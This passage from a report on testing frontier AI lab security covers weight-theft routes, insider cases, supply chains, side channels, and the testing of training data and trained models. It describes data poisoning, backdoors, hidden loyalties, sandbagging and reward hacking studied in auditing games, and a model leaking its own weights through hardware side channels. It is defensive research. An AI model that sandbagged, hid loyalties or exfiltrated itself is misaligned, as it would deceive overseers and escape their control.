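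Banerjee and Aarne would also use separate teams to break into the infrastructure and to attack the model, because few people are expert in both. The model team would be given the access that the other team is trying to gain. *AI Security Priorities* instead recommends that elite red teams combine both kinds of expertise. Separate teams are easier to find, but they could miss the combined attacks that Sinha and colleagues warn about.

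### What SL5 would require

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes a lab that could plausibly withstand an OC5 operation. They mainly have in mind a lab close to fully automating its own AI research. The lab would develop and use its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to outside networks. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building and running only approved code. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent theft of the weights even if other defences failed.

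With a limit of one gigabyte a day, for example, an attacker would need about five and a half years to copy the two-terabyte file over the network. Skill and patience would help the attacker much less against this limit than against an alarm. Giving the red team access is a good way to test this kind of defence, because even a modest team can start inside an enclave and check whether the limit holds. The team would still need to consider whether an attacker could have tampered with the limiting hardware before delivery, or could carry the weights out on a storage device.

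The standard is a target, and the draft is only version 0.1. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so that labs have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force behind it wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether all of this is possible. They ask whether companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect harmful material that a skilled adversary has hidden in training data. They are also unsure whether encrypted long-distance links between sites can withstand attack by a state. If they can't, labs might be unable to split a training run across several sites. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has the narrower goal of protecting models after training, in purpose-built SL5 facilities that would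 require limited connectivity and fixed software.

### Where labs stand now

There is little public evidence of how secure frontier labs are. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some seemed to be much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 task force, which works with people from the labs, so the estimate may reflect private knowledge. But Thiergart presented it as a personal judgement, said nobody had stated these levels publicly, and gave no test results. The estimate is also a year and a half old.

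Nevo reaches a compatible conclusion about the top of the scale, that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of frontier AI while defending it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. Nevo also reads Google DeepMind's published plan as committing the company to only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. The company's actual defences could be stronger or weaker than that commitment. For the lower levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" similar measures for their insights.

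Better evidence would require agreed tests. *AI Security Priorities* found no standard specifications for elite red-teaming. Without them, labs have no reliable way to show outsiders how they would fare against OC5. Work on standards for the defences has begun. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop by NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3.

If Thiergart's estimate is still roughly right, most labs would learn more from an OC3 exercise than from one that imitates a top state. They can hire a team to run it. The exercise should include an insider scenario, because RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks for a lab at SL2 and the SL2 measures are not designed to stop them. Labs that want the option of SL5 cannot put off all testing against stronger attackers, because buildings and chips take years to replace. They could start by placing a red team inside a prototype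 enclave before they build the full-scale version.

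## Testing people, suppliers, hardware and software

An attacker can reach a lab's secrets through its people, suppliers, hardware or software. In a 2025 brief for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Miyazono proposes a scheduled exercise for American labs and suggests what a red team and a blue team could each do about all four.

| Target | Red team | Blue team |
|---|---|---|
| People | Try to deceive staff at frontier labs | Run background checks on lab and data-centre staff who work with training data, training algorithms or the model |
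| Suppliers | Assess the supply chains for high-performance computers and report how easy and costly attacks on them would be | Protect the supply chains with simple tools, such as cameras, and with cryptography |
| Hardware | Demonstrate how a model could leak itself through side effects of the hardware | Develop ways to check that machines are running the intended work |
| Software | Use the most advanced language models to look for weaknesses in labs' security | Develop tools that prove mathematically that software is secure in specified ways |

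These are proposals for a three-year government programme that would follow a 180-day pilot. Miyazono expects the organisers to settle the objectives during the pilot.

Some of the pairs are better matched than others. In the software row, both teams work on the same weaknesses, with one searching for them and the other trying to prove that there are none. In the people row, they work on different problems. Background checks are meant to find employees who might betray the lab, but deception also works on loyal employees, so a red team could trick half the staff without learning how good the checks are.

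### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

For the theft of model weights, RAND offers a more detailed guide. Its 38 routes of attack fall into nine categories.

| Category | Routes | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits flaws in software, whether or not the maker knows about them |
| Existing credentials | 4 | Obtains or extends a real user's access |
| Access control system | 4 | Defeats the system that decides who may log in |
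| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a badly configured system, a less secure copy or a weaker way to log in |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, or reconstructs or imitates the model |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches isolated networks, eavesdrops or reads side effects of the hardware |
| Physical access | 7 | Gets to the machines, by anything from evading door controls to a military takeover |
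| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through the equipment, code or vendors that the lab relies on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes or blackmails staff, gets an agent hired or puts pressure on the organisation |

RAND included most routes because somebody had already used them successfully against a real target. It added a few that most of the commenting experts considered new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence. The list covers only theft, so an exercise about sabotage would need other scenarios.

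The first four categories are ordinary cybersecurity, and the experts largely agreed about how feasible the 15 routes in them are. They disagreed widely about the 18 routes in the last four categories. On the five AI-specific routes, most agreed that the uncertainty was substantial. Expert opinion is therefore least reliable for people, suppliers and hardware, where a lab could learn most from a good exercise. But tests of people and suppliers are harder to arrange than tests of the lab's own software.

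### People

An employee can give an attacker a password, a document, an explanation of a training method or an approval that nobody else will question. An insider can also help with attack routes in most of RAND's other categories, so the insider threat is larger than the five routes listed under human intelligence suggest.

Outsiders also try to deceive staff. In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a group with apparent links to China had tried to phish its employees (Fortune, 2024). China's government has repeatedly denied that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks.

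The best-documented theft by an insider took place at Google. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, the software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. By early 2023 Ding was setting up an AI company in China, and he assured potential investors that he knew how to copy Google's technology and adapt it into an AI supercomputer. He was still a Google employee when he downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023.

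In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August a federal judge threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the theft convictions but found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* has details of the ruling). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

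The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet the thief still took thousands of pages over about eleven months. A lab could therefore test for this kind of theft without an elite red team. It could ask a trusted employee with ordinary access to collect marked documents over several months, and record how many days pass before somebody asks why.

The second case is more recent and still undecided in court. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The FBI arrested an engineer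 who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. Ifeng reported in November 2026 that he had pleaded not guilty.

According to the criminal complaint, security cameras had recorded the engineer near the conference room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. He had also used a productivity tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. The room had no camera of its own. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI installed one after finding the device, and that it filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

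Finding the recorder within two days was a good result for the defenders. But if the complaint is accurate, there were earlier signs that nobody had put together. Each was weak, since employees often walk past meeting rooms and look up calendars. An exercise could show whether a lab's security staff can connect such signs before a device is in place, and how many innocent employees they would have to investigate.

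American officials presented both cases as threats from abroad. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors said the Saudi government had booked flights for the engineer and his family, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail. But the judge released him on a $1 million bond in November, saying "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The judge set the trial for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

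These two cases show how hard it is to prove a link to a state, even after a long investigation or a full trial, but they are too few to show how often foreign states recruit lab employees. A lab should therefore design its tests around what an employee can access. Selecting employees by nationality would treat many loyal people as suspects and overlook a disgruntled employee from the lab's own country.

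### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

Ding took technical documents, and the recorder at OpenAI could have captured only conversations, so both cases concern what staff know and write down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use four properties of algorithmic insights to explain why such secrets are harder to protect than weights.

A limit of one gigabyte a day on outgoing data would delay the theft of a two-terabyte weights file by years, but it would not stop the theft of an idea. A two-page description of a training method takes up about five kilobytes, so someone could send out 200,000 copies a day without exceeding the limit, and an engineer could also remember the method without sending any data.

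Staff can use the weights without being able to read the file, but engineers have to learn how a technique works to apply it. Each additional person who needs the technique is therefore another person an attacker can approach.

A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but a training recipe usually exists in several forms. A thief needs only one of these forms, and each requires a different defence.

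Outsiders can sometimes work out part of an insight behind a model from its test results, answers or response speed. Security measures inside the lab can't prevent this once the model is on sale.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. They list 44 routes by which insights can escape, six more than RAND lists for model weights. Their experts rated the routes that involve people and careless procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. However, only 20 experts took part, and each answered yes or no for a given route before the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought a route would work, not that it has a high chance of success.

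Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that fewer people know all of it and fewer devices hold it. They set out five insight security levels, each of which also assumes suitable protection for the model weights. At level 3, a lab formally classifies its information, divides its network and runs a programme to detect insider threats. At levels 4 and 5, it may need shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

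Such measures would slow research down, because researchers improve one another's ideas by talking and the strictest compartments would prevent those conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights. They leave each lab to decide which insights to protect this way, and note that people disagree about whether society gains or loses when a general improvement in AI spreads.

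To test whether a red team can steal an insight rather than a dummy file, a lab could invent a technique, name it and brief one research group on it as if it were real. The red team would then have to describe the technique correctly. If the lab gave several groups slightly different versions, the description would also show which group it came from. The control team would need to keep the fake technique harmless and short-lived, because researchers might otherwise spend weeks trying to use it.

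### The limits of testing staff

A red team can attack a server without harming it if it restores the server afterwards, but people remember being deceived. A lab that adopts the ECB's ban on bribes, threats and blackmail still has to decide which deceptions are acceptable.

**Consent** is difficult because employees who agree to a particular test know that it is coming. A lab can instead ask for general consent when employees join, telling them that tests take place, which methods are off limits and who will see the results. This is weaker than the consent of a volunteer in an experiment, since an employee may feel unable to refuse. It also doesn't cover guards and engineers employed by the data-centre company.

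**Deception** can hurt people even when the test goes as planned. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy tested its staff with an email that promised a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 employees fell for it, according to the Arizona news site Copper Courier, and the company apologised after public criticism. A lab could avoid messages about pay, illness, redundancy or family. Real attackers use these subjects because they work, so leaving them out will make staff look harder to deceive than they are, but that inaccuracy is worth accepting to avoid hurting them.

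**Privacy** limits what a red team may find out. A spy looking for someone to recruit would want to know which researchers have debts, a sick parent or relatives living under a hostile government. If a red team compiled that list, the lab would hold intimate facts about its own employees that a thief could steal. The background investigations that Miyazono proposes collect some of the same facts, but the employee knows about them and can correct mistakes. A lab could test its vetting with a fictional applicant who has a flaw in their record. If the applicant received an offer, the red team would have succeeded and the test would end.

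Security depends partly on trust. OpenAI's own staff found the recorder, and a lab needs employees to report odd devices, strange requests and their own mistakes. If the lab humiliates someone for opening a message, that person may not report the next one. The red team can reduce this risk by reporting results by department, without names. Managers should also agree in advance not to punish anyone the red team deceives.

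Repeatedly deceiving staff with test messages may bring little benefit. Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Training lowered the rate at which staff fell for the messages by less than two percentage points. Hospital staff differ from AI researchers, but the study was large and ran in normal working conditions.

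A lab can also learn only so much this way, because it can predict without deceiving anyone that at least one person on a large staff will almost certainly fall for a well-prepared message. Suppose that each of the imagined lab's 800 employees has only a 1% chance of falling for one. If the red team contacts all of them, the chance that at least one is fooled is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 99.97%.

A lab would often do better to assume that an employee has believed a deceptive message, and to give the red team that person's account with their agreement. This doesn't show how quickly the first employee reports a suspicious message, which is useful to know and which a lab could measure by sending a few mild messages each year. If one employee reports a message within five minutes and the security team blocks it for everyone else, it matters much less that others would have believed it.

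### Suppliers

A lab's suppliers may hold its information, run its machines or write the software it depends on. An attacker who breaks into a supplier can use the supplier's existing access to the lab, and may reach several labs at once. RAND lists three supply-chain attack routes and separately includes deliberate tampering with machine-learning components among its AI-specific routes.

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied data from one of its suppliers, Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. The data included names and email addresses, but no conversations, passwords or payment details. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. Until then, OpenAI could not establish exactly which customers the theft had affected. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after receiving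 the data.

Attackers can also use other suppliers to get into a lab's own systems. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported that the security startup Cathedral had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

Labs also give secrets to customers and research partners. According to RAND, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND cites cases involving Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers before a copy appeared online in 2023. Mistral's chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked its model. Neither leak required anyone to break into the company. A red team that attacks only the lab's own network would miss this route, even though it takes little effort to check which outsiders hold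 a copy and on what terms.

In Miyazono's table, the red team's task for suppliers is to write a study. One reason to prefer a study to an attack is that a lab cannot give permission to attack another company. A study of the ease and cost of attacking suppliers would help a lab decide which ones to worry about, but it would depend on the red team's judgement, and RAND's experts gave very different answers about supply-chain attacks. An exercise can replace some of that judgement with evidence in three ways that need little or no intrusion into a supplier's systems.

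1. The control team gives the red team the same access that a supplier's software or staff already have. The red team then finds out how far an attacker could get from there. At the imagined lab, it would start with the data-centre contractor's old account.
2. The control team and one person at the supplier pretend that the supplier has discovered a breach. They measure how long the news takes to reach somebody at the lab who can cut the connection.
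3. With the supplier's agreement, the red team makes a harmless, recorded change to one machine before delivery. The lab learns whether its checks on arrival would find it.

The third test would examine the defences Miyazono gives the blue team. Cameras can show who handled a machine in a warehouse or on a loading dock. Cryptographic checks can show that a chip has the identity and built-in software its maker approved. Neither helps if the attacker works for the maker and alters the product before the maker approves it. A lab could compare parts from different batches or pay a laboratory to take some apart, but taking them apart would destroy expensive chips, and a single altered chip among tens of thousands would probably go undetected.

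### Hardware

Weights must be in the chips' memory while a model runs, so an attacker who controls the hardware may be able to read or change them. The hardware's designs are valuable too, as Ding's theft showed. A red team can test some of RAND's physical routes to the machines, such as getting past door controls, if the building's owner agrees. Nobody can safely rehearse an armed break-in or a military takeover with guards who think it is real. The lab and the authorities can only talk through their response to those attacks or hold an announced drill.

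For hardware, Miyazono wants the red team to find out whether a model could send out its own weights through side channels. These are side effects of computing, such as changes in power use, timing or radio emissions, that can reveal what a computer is processing. Most discussions of side channels concern an outside spy who listens in, but here the model itself would be the attacker. RAND's experts disagreed particularly strongly about side channels in general. A demonstration on a replica could settle part of the argument by measuring how much data gets out per hour. At one kilobyte a second, for instance, two terabytes would take about 63 years to send, while the two-page training method would take five seconds.

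Independent teams have tested chips that run AI models and found security flaws. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits reported that some graphics chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not keep data confidential, because one program could recover data that another had left in the chip's memory. The team used this flaw to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. In 2025 Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto attacked the integrity of image-recognition models by causing memory errors in an Nvidia workstation chip, which reduced the models' accuracy from about 80% to under 1%.

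Neither test directly shows that somebody could do the same at a frontier lab. Trail of Bits found no such leak on the Nvidia chips it tested, and Lin and colleagues reported that switching on the chip's error correction would counter their attack. Both attacks required the attacker to run a program on the same chip as the victim, so they are more relevant to a lab that rents shared machines than to one that keeps its training cluster to itself. But both teams found weaknesses that the manufacturers had shipped, and a lab buying the chips would have had little chance of finding them through an ordinary penetration test.

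The blue team's task in this row is to verify that machines run the intended work. A reliable check could reveal that somebody had secretly added a program to a training cluster or was using idle chips to run a stolen model. It might not reveal a leak through a side channel, because a machine could give off the signal while doing only approved work. A lab would need shielding or a limit on what leaves the building to prevent that kind of leak. The check therefore covers only part of the risk that the red team would demonstrate, so a lab that built it could still fail the red team's test.

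### Software

Attackers want control of the software that stores weights, starts training runs and answers customers' requests. Labs write some of this software and get the rest from chip makers and open-source projects, so a flaw in a common package may affect many labs. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz reported a set of flaws in Triton, Nvidia's widely used software for running AI models. An attacker without an account could have combined the flaws to take over a server, and might then have stolen the models on it or changed their answers. Nvidia released a corrected version. Outsiders would have to test each lab to learn whether it used Triton and how many other barriers protected the software there.

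Miyazono proposed in 2025 that the red team use advanced language models to find weaknesses in labs' security. The idea is easy to justify now that AI models can break into hardened simulated networks without help, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. A lab changes its software every day, so a human red team that returns once a year tests only one version. AI models could repeat the search after every important change, within limits that the lab sets.

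A red team's failure to find a flaw proves little, because someone else might find one. The blue team can get a stronger result from formal verification, in which engineers state a property precisely, such as "only approved users can read the weights", and then prove that the code always has it. If the proof is correct, the property has no exceptions within the system that the engineers described.

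The property applies only "within the system". Suppose the imagined lab proves it for its training software. To do so, the lab would have to fix the fault that lets every logged-in user read the weights. The proof would not remove the former contractor from the list of approved users, since the software would correctly treat him as one. Nor would it cover a second copy of the weights on another server. RAND's category of bypassing the main defences consists entirely of problems like these.

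A lab that can use both methods should therefore give its red team the proof and ask it to attack the assumptions. The team would look for users who should no longer be on the approved list, copies the engineers forgot, and hardware that does not behave as the proof requires. Proofs take a lot of expert work, so a lab would probably begin with the small programs that control access to the weights and rely on searches for most of its other software.

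## Testing training data, training runs and deployed models

A lab can easily check whether somebody has altered a finished weights file. It calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compares it with the one it recorded when training ended. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums as a defence against an attacker who replaces a sound model with a poisoned one. They also expect developers to notice crude changes to the weights, because the model would suddenly perform worse than the copies saved earlier in training.

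Neither check helps if the attacker poisoned the training data, because the lab then records the checksum of an already compromised file and every later comparison matches. During training, the weights change at every step, so the lab has no fixed file to compare them with. An exercise on this part of the pipeline therefore has to test whether the lab can spot bad data before training or bad behaviour afterwards.

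### Four kinds of tampering

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish four results that an attacker might want. Suppose the imagined lab is training a model that writes software.

| Tampering | What the model would do | How testers might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation | Write worse code for everybody | Ordinary performance tests |
| Bias | Favour one government's views whenever politics comes up | Many questions on political subjects |
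| Backdoor | Add a security flaw when a particular phrase appears in a project | Only a test that happens to include the trigger, or an examination of the model's internal workings |
| Hidden loyalty | Serve one person or state in many situations, choosing when and how | No reliable method, because there may be no single trigger or fixed action to look for |

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place backdoors and hidden loyalties on a continuous scale. At one end, a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. Further along, a wider range of circumstances triggers the behaviour, and the response varies with the situation. Banerjee and Aarne add that the same poisoned data might produce a simple bias in a weak model and deliberate scheming in a stronger one.

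The last three rows of Miyazono's table of proposed tasks cover data, training and deployment.

| Target | Red team | Blue team |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Develop and demonstrate subtle data poisoning | Develop new tools for selecting and filtering data |
| Training | Create harmless code words that activate hidden behaviour in real frontier models | Detect backdoors and make it harder for users to get round a model's safeguards |
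| Deployed models | Catalogue ways round the safeguards, test for extreme persuasive ability under controlled conditions, and attempt to take over internal systems | Find better ways to detect misaligned models and to limit what an untrusted model can do |

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

An outsider can poison pretraining data by publishing text where a lab is likely to collect it, but cannot control whether the text survives the lab's filters. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually needs an insider to reach it. Banerjee and Aarne think such an attack may succeed more often, because the insider can study the filters and labs may check this data less carefully. They also report that in 2025 an outside security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its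 R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safeguards.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They chose a backdoor that was easy to measure, in which the model should produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally the rest of the time.

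The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. In separate post-training experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

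Banerjee and Aarne take the finding to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. Anthropic, which took part in the study, is more cautious in its own account and considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. For a frontier lab, the study leaves at least four questions open:

- **Size.** Banerjee and Aarne use a model of five trillion parameters as an example of a frontier model. That is almost 400 times as large as the largest one in the study.
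- **Complexity.** Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. When Lamerton and Roger trained models under matched conditions, a backdoor with a fixed trigger took hold almost completely within 1,000 examples, but a narrow hidden loyalty took hold much more slowly.
- **Survival.** Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through realistic post-training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The DeepSeek case suggests that some planted behaviour can survive, but it is a single case.
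- **Access.** The researchers put their documents straight into the training data. An outsider would first have to get them through the lab's collection and filtering, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing enough of them.

Filtering can raise the number of poisoned documents an attacker must publish. If a filter catches 99.9% of them, the attacker must publish 250,000 for 250 to get through. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation and stress that this would still be a small share of a frontier model's training data. But that many documents would be much harder to produce and place unnoticed. The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot write documents the filter is especially likely to miss. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which an AI model failed to remove poisoned examples even after being told exactly how the attack worked.

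### Auditing games

If poisoned data gets through the filters, the lab has to find its effects in the trained model. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which a red team trains hidden behaviour into a model and a blue team tries to discover it.

In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, blue teams with different kinds of access looked for a model's hidden behaviour. The behaviour was reward hacking, which means aiming for a high score in training instead of doing the task properly. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026). Lamerton and Roger report that tools for examining a model's internal workings could reveal the hidden objective, but questioning the model directly never did under realistic conditions.

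In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave their blue team pairs of similar models, one normal and one with an undesirable behaviour or weakness. The blue team had to identify the flawed model and, ideally, the flaw. It could ask for hints. It could converse with the models in every round and examine their internal workings in all but the third.

| Round | Difference between the twins | Result |
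|---|---|---|
| 1 | An image model labels any picture with a small red triangle as a truck | The best method chose correctly 82% of the time without hints and 100% with one, but never recovered the triangle |
| 2 | An image model is easier to fool with slightly altered pictures | Correct without hints |
| 3 | A chatbot has secret instructions and private (invented) data about the user | The blue team recovered the full instructions without hints |
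| 4 | A chatbot claims that incurable diseases can be cured | The blue team failed to identify the behaviour, even with hints |
| 5 | A chatbot subtly promotes a brand of detergent | Found with a few hints |
| 6 | A chatbot has lost its knowledge of the Harry Potter books | Found only with very strong hints |

In most rounds where the red team had retrained a language model, the outcome depended on hints. Without hints, the blue team did not know which of the many possible subjects to ask about. In the fourth round, it noticed that one of the two models it was comparing had extra components, but only because the red team had built the two models differently. The language models were small, and a random guess between the two models is right half the time. A lab that suspects tampering has no clean twin for comparison, although it could compare its model with earlier copies from the same training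 run.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game about sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than it can (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Labs often decide how much protection a model needs by measuring its dangerous abilities, so a model that hides them could go on sale with too few safeguards. Each team had three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. It gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

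In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal workings, but could not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. It correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared one honest model, but stopped suspecting Oak, the other sandbagger. It finished with two of the five correct, one fewer than if it had declared every model honest.

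The red team won mainly because it had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. The odd habits also caused false alarms in the tool meant to detect deception inside the models. And the blue team had no time to train Oak on hacking tasks, the only ones on which it underperformed. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's hidden ability appeared.

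Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full abilities of both sandbagging models. Some honest models also improved, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training whether or not they have detected sandbagging. They warn that one blue team and ten models, including five from a trial game, are too few to estimate how often a method works. Real sandbagging might also be harder to remove than the kind they trained into these models.

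Lamerton and Roger varied what testers knew about a model's loyalty to one politician. They trained models of three sizes to encourage political violence when a user expressed extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations and almost never in similar conversations about other politicians. The testers could only converse with the models, using five standard techniques or an automated auditing tool. They found nothing when they knew only that a loyalty might exist, or when they also knew which circumstances activated it. When they knew the politician's name, the five techniques exposed the loyalty in 0% to 17% of attempts.

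Checking the training data worked better. An AI model that rated samples of the data for signs of trouble could pick out poisoned conversations, though less precisely as their share fell. The lowest share in this experiment was about 3%, so a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about three poisoned ones. At the poisoning rate of Souly and colleagues' largest models, fewer than two documents in a million would be poisoned, so a sample of 100 would almost never contain any, and a lab would have to screen all its data.

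The largest programme on backdoor detection had similar difficulties. TrojAI, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, asked teams to build automatic backdoor detectors and tested them in competitive rounds. The programme later expanded to cover more types of AI and the removal of backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches to detection. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was fast but worked poorly on large models. Working backwards to find the trigger was arguably more successful but needed much more computing power, and the report considers it infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs. The report also describes completely removing a known backdoor as an unsolved problem.

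TrojAI also found "natural" backdoors, which nobody had planted. For example, a model may learn from its data that cows stand on grass, and then misjudge any picture with a grassy background. An attacker could exploit this shortcut like a planted trigger. A lab that finds a trigger in a real model therefore cannot conclude that somebody tampered with it. In an exercise, the control team can check whether the trigger was planted, because it has a record of what the red team did.

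False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in these games. In the sandbagging game, two of the five models were sandbagging. Suppose that only one model in 100 is compromised, and that a test catches 90% of compromised models but also flags 10% of clean ones. Only about one in twelve flagged models would then be compromised. A lab that relied on this test could discard many expensive clean models, so an exercise should include clean models and count how many of them the blue team flags.

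### Testing without ruining a training run

Most of these experiments used small models that the researchers could risk damaging. Poisoning a real frontier training run could irreversibly damage the model and waste millions of dollars in computing. Banerjee and Aarne therefore propose that red teams attack replicas that have separate computers, a copy of the training process and representative versions of the model. The red team would start with every advantage and lose some in each later round.

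The first round is informative mainly if the red team loses, because a blue team that stops attackers who have full access and know its defences can be fairly confident of stopping weaker ones. Lamerton and Roger used a similar series of levels for the blue team, giving the testers more information at each level. A lab could combine the two methods to find out, for example, whether its auditors can catch an insider's backdoor if they know which dataset the insider could reach.

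Banerjee and Aarne doubt that replicas are realistic enough. A lab would probably use a much smaller model to save money. The study by Souly and colleagues is somewhat reassuring about simple backdoors, since the number of documents needed to plant one hardly changed between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. It isn't reassuring about hidden loyalties. If the same data can have a worse effect on a more capable model, a small replica may look harmless when the full model would not.

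Poisoned pretraining data is the hardest case, and Banerjee and Aarne say they do not know how to test it. The poison has to survive all later training, so the red team may not learn whether it worked until the end of development. If the poison worked in a real run and the lab could not remove it, the lab might have to start again, which Banerjee and Aarne say would be financially catastrophic.

A lab could still test the stages separately:

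1. The control team puts marked samples into the real data supply and checks whether the filters catch them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this as a routine check on the filters. The control team would remove any that got through before training began.
2. The lab copies a partly trained model and continues training the copy with harmless poisoned data. Souly and colleagues used this method for some experiments because full training runs cost too much.
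3. The lab puts the copy through its normal post-training, so that it learns whether the planted behaviour survives.
4. Auditors who do not know what the red team planted examine the copy alongside clean ones.

The control team would need to keep the poisoned copies out of the real training run and delete them afterwards. Success at every stage would not prove that the whole attack works, because the documents that get past the filters may not be the ones whose effects survive post-training. A fair test would use the same documents at every stage.

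Miyazono proposes a riskier but more realistic test. In the 180-day pilot, the red team would try to poison training data sources in harmless, detectable ways from day 60 and demonstrate the results on released models by day 180. Four months is very little time for a lab to collect data, pretrain a frontier model on it and release the model. The red team could meet the deadline more easily by further training an already public model, but that would not test the lab's data collection or filters.

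The three-year programme would put harmless code words into real frontier models. This would answer the doubts about replicas, since the red team would face the lab's actual data, staff and audits. However, customers would be using a model with a deliberately hidden behaviour. A code word that makes a model recite a poem does no harm in itself, but nobody has a reliable way to remove it completely or to rule out side effects. A lab could reduce the risk by waiting until the replica tests have worked, and then putting code words only into a model reserved for its own staff.

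### Deployed models

Once a model is in use, attackers can try to influence it without changing its weights. Many models now work as agents, which read emails, web pages or code and then take actions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material to make the agent do something its user does not want.

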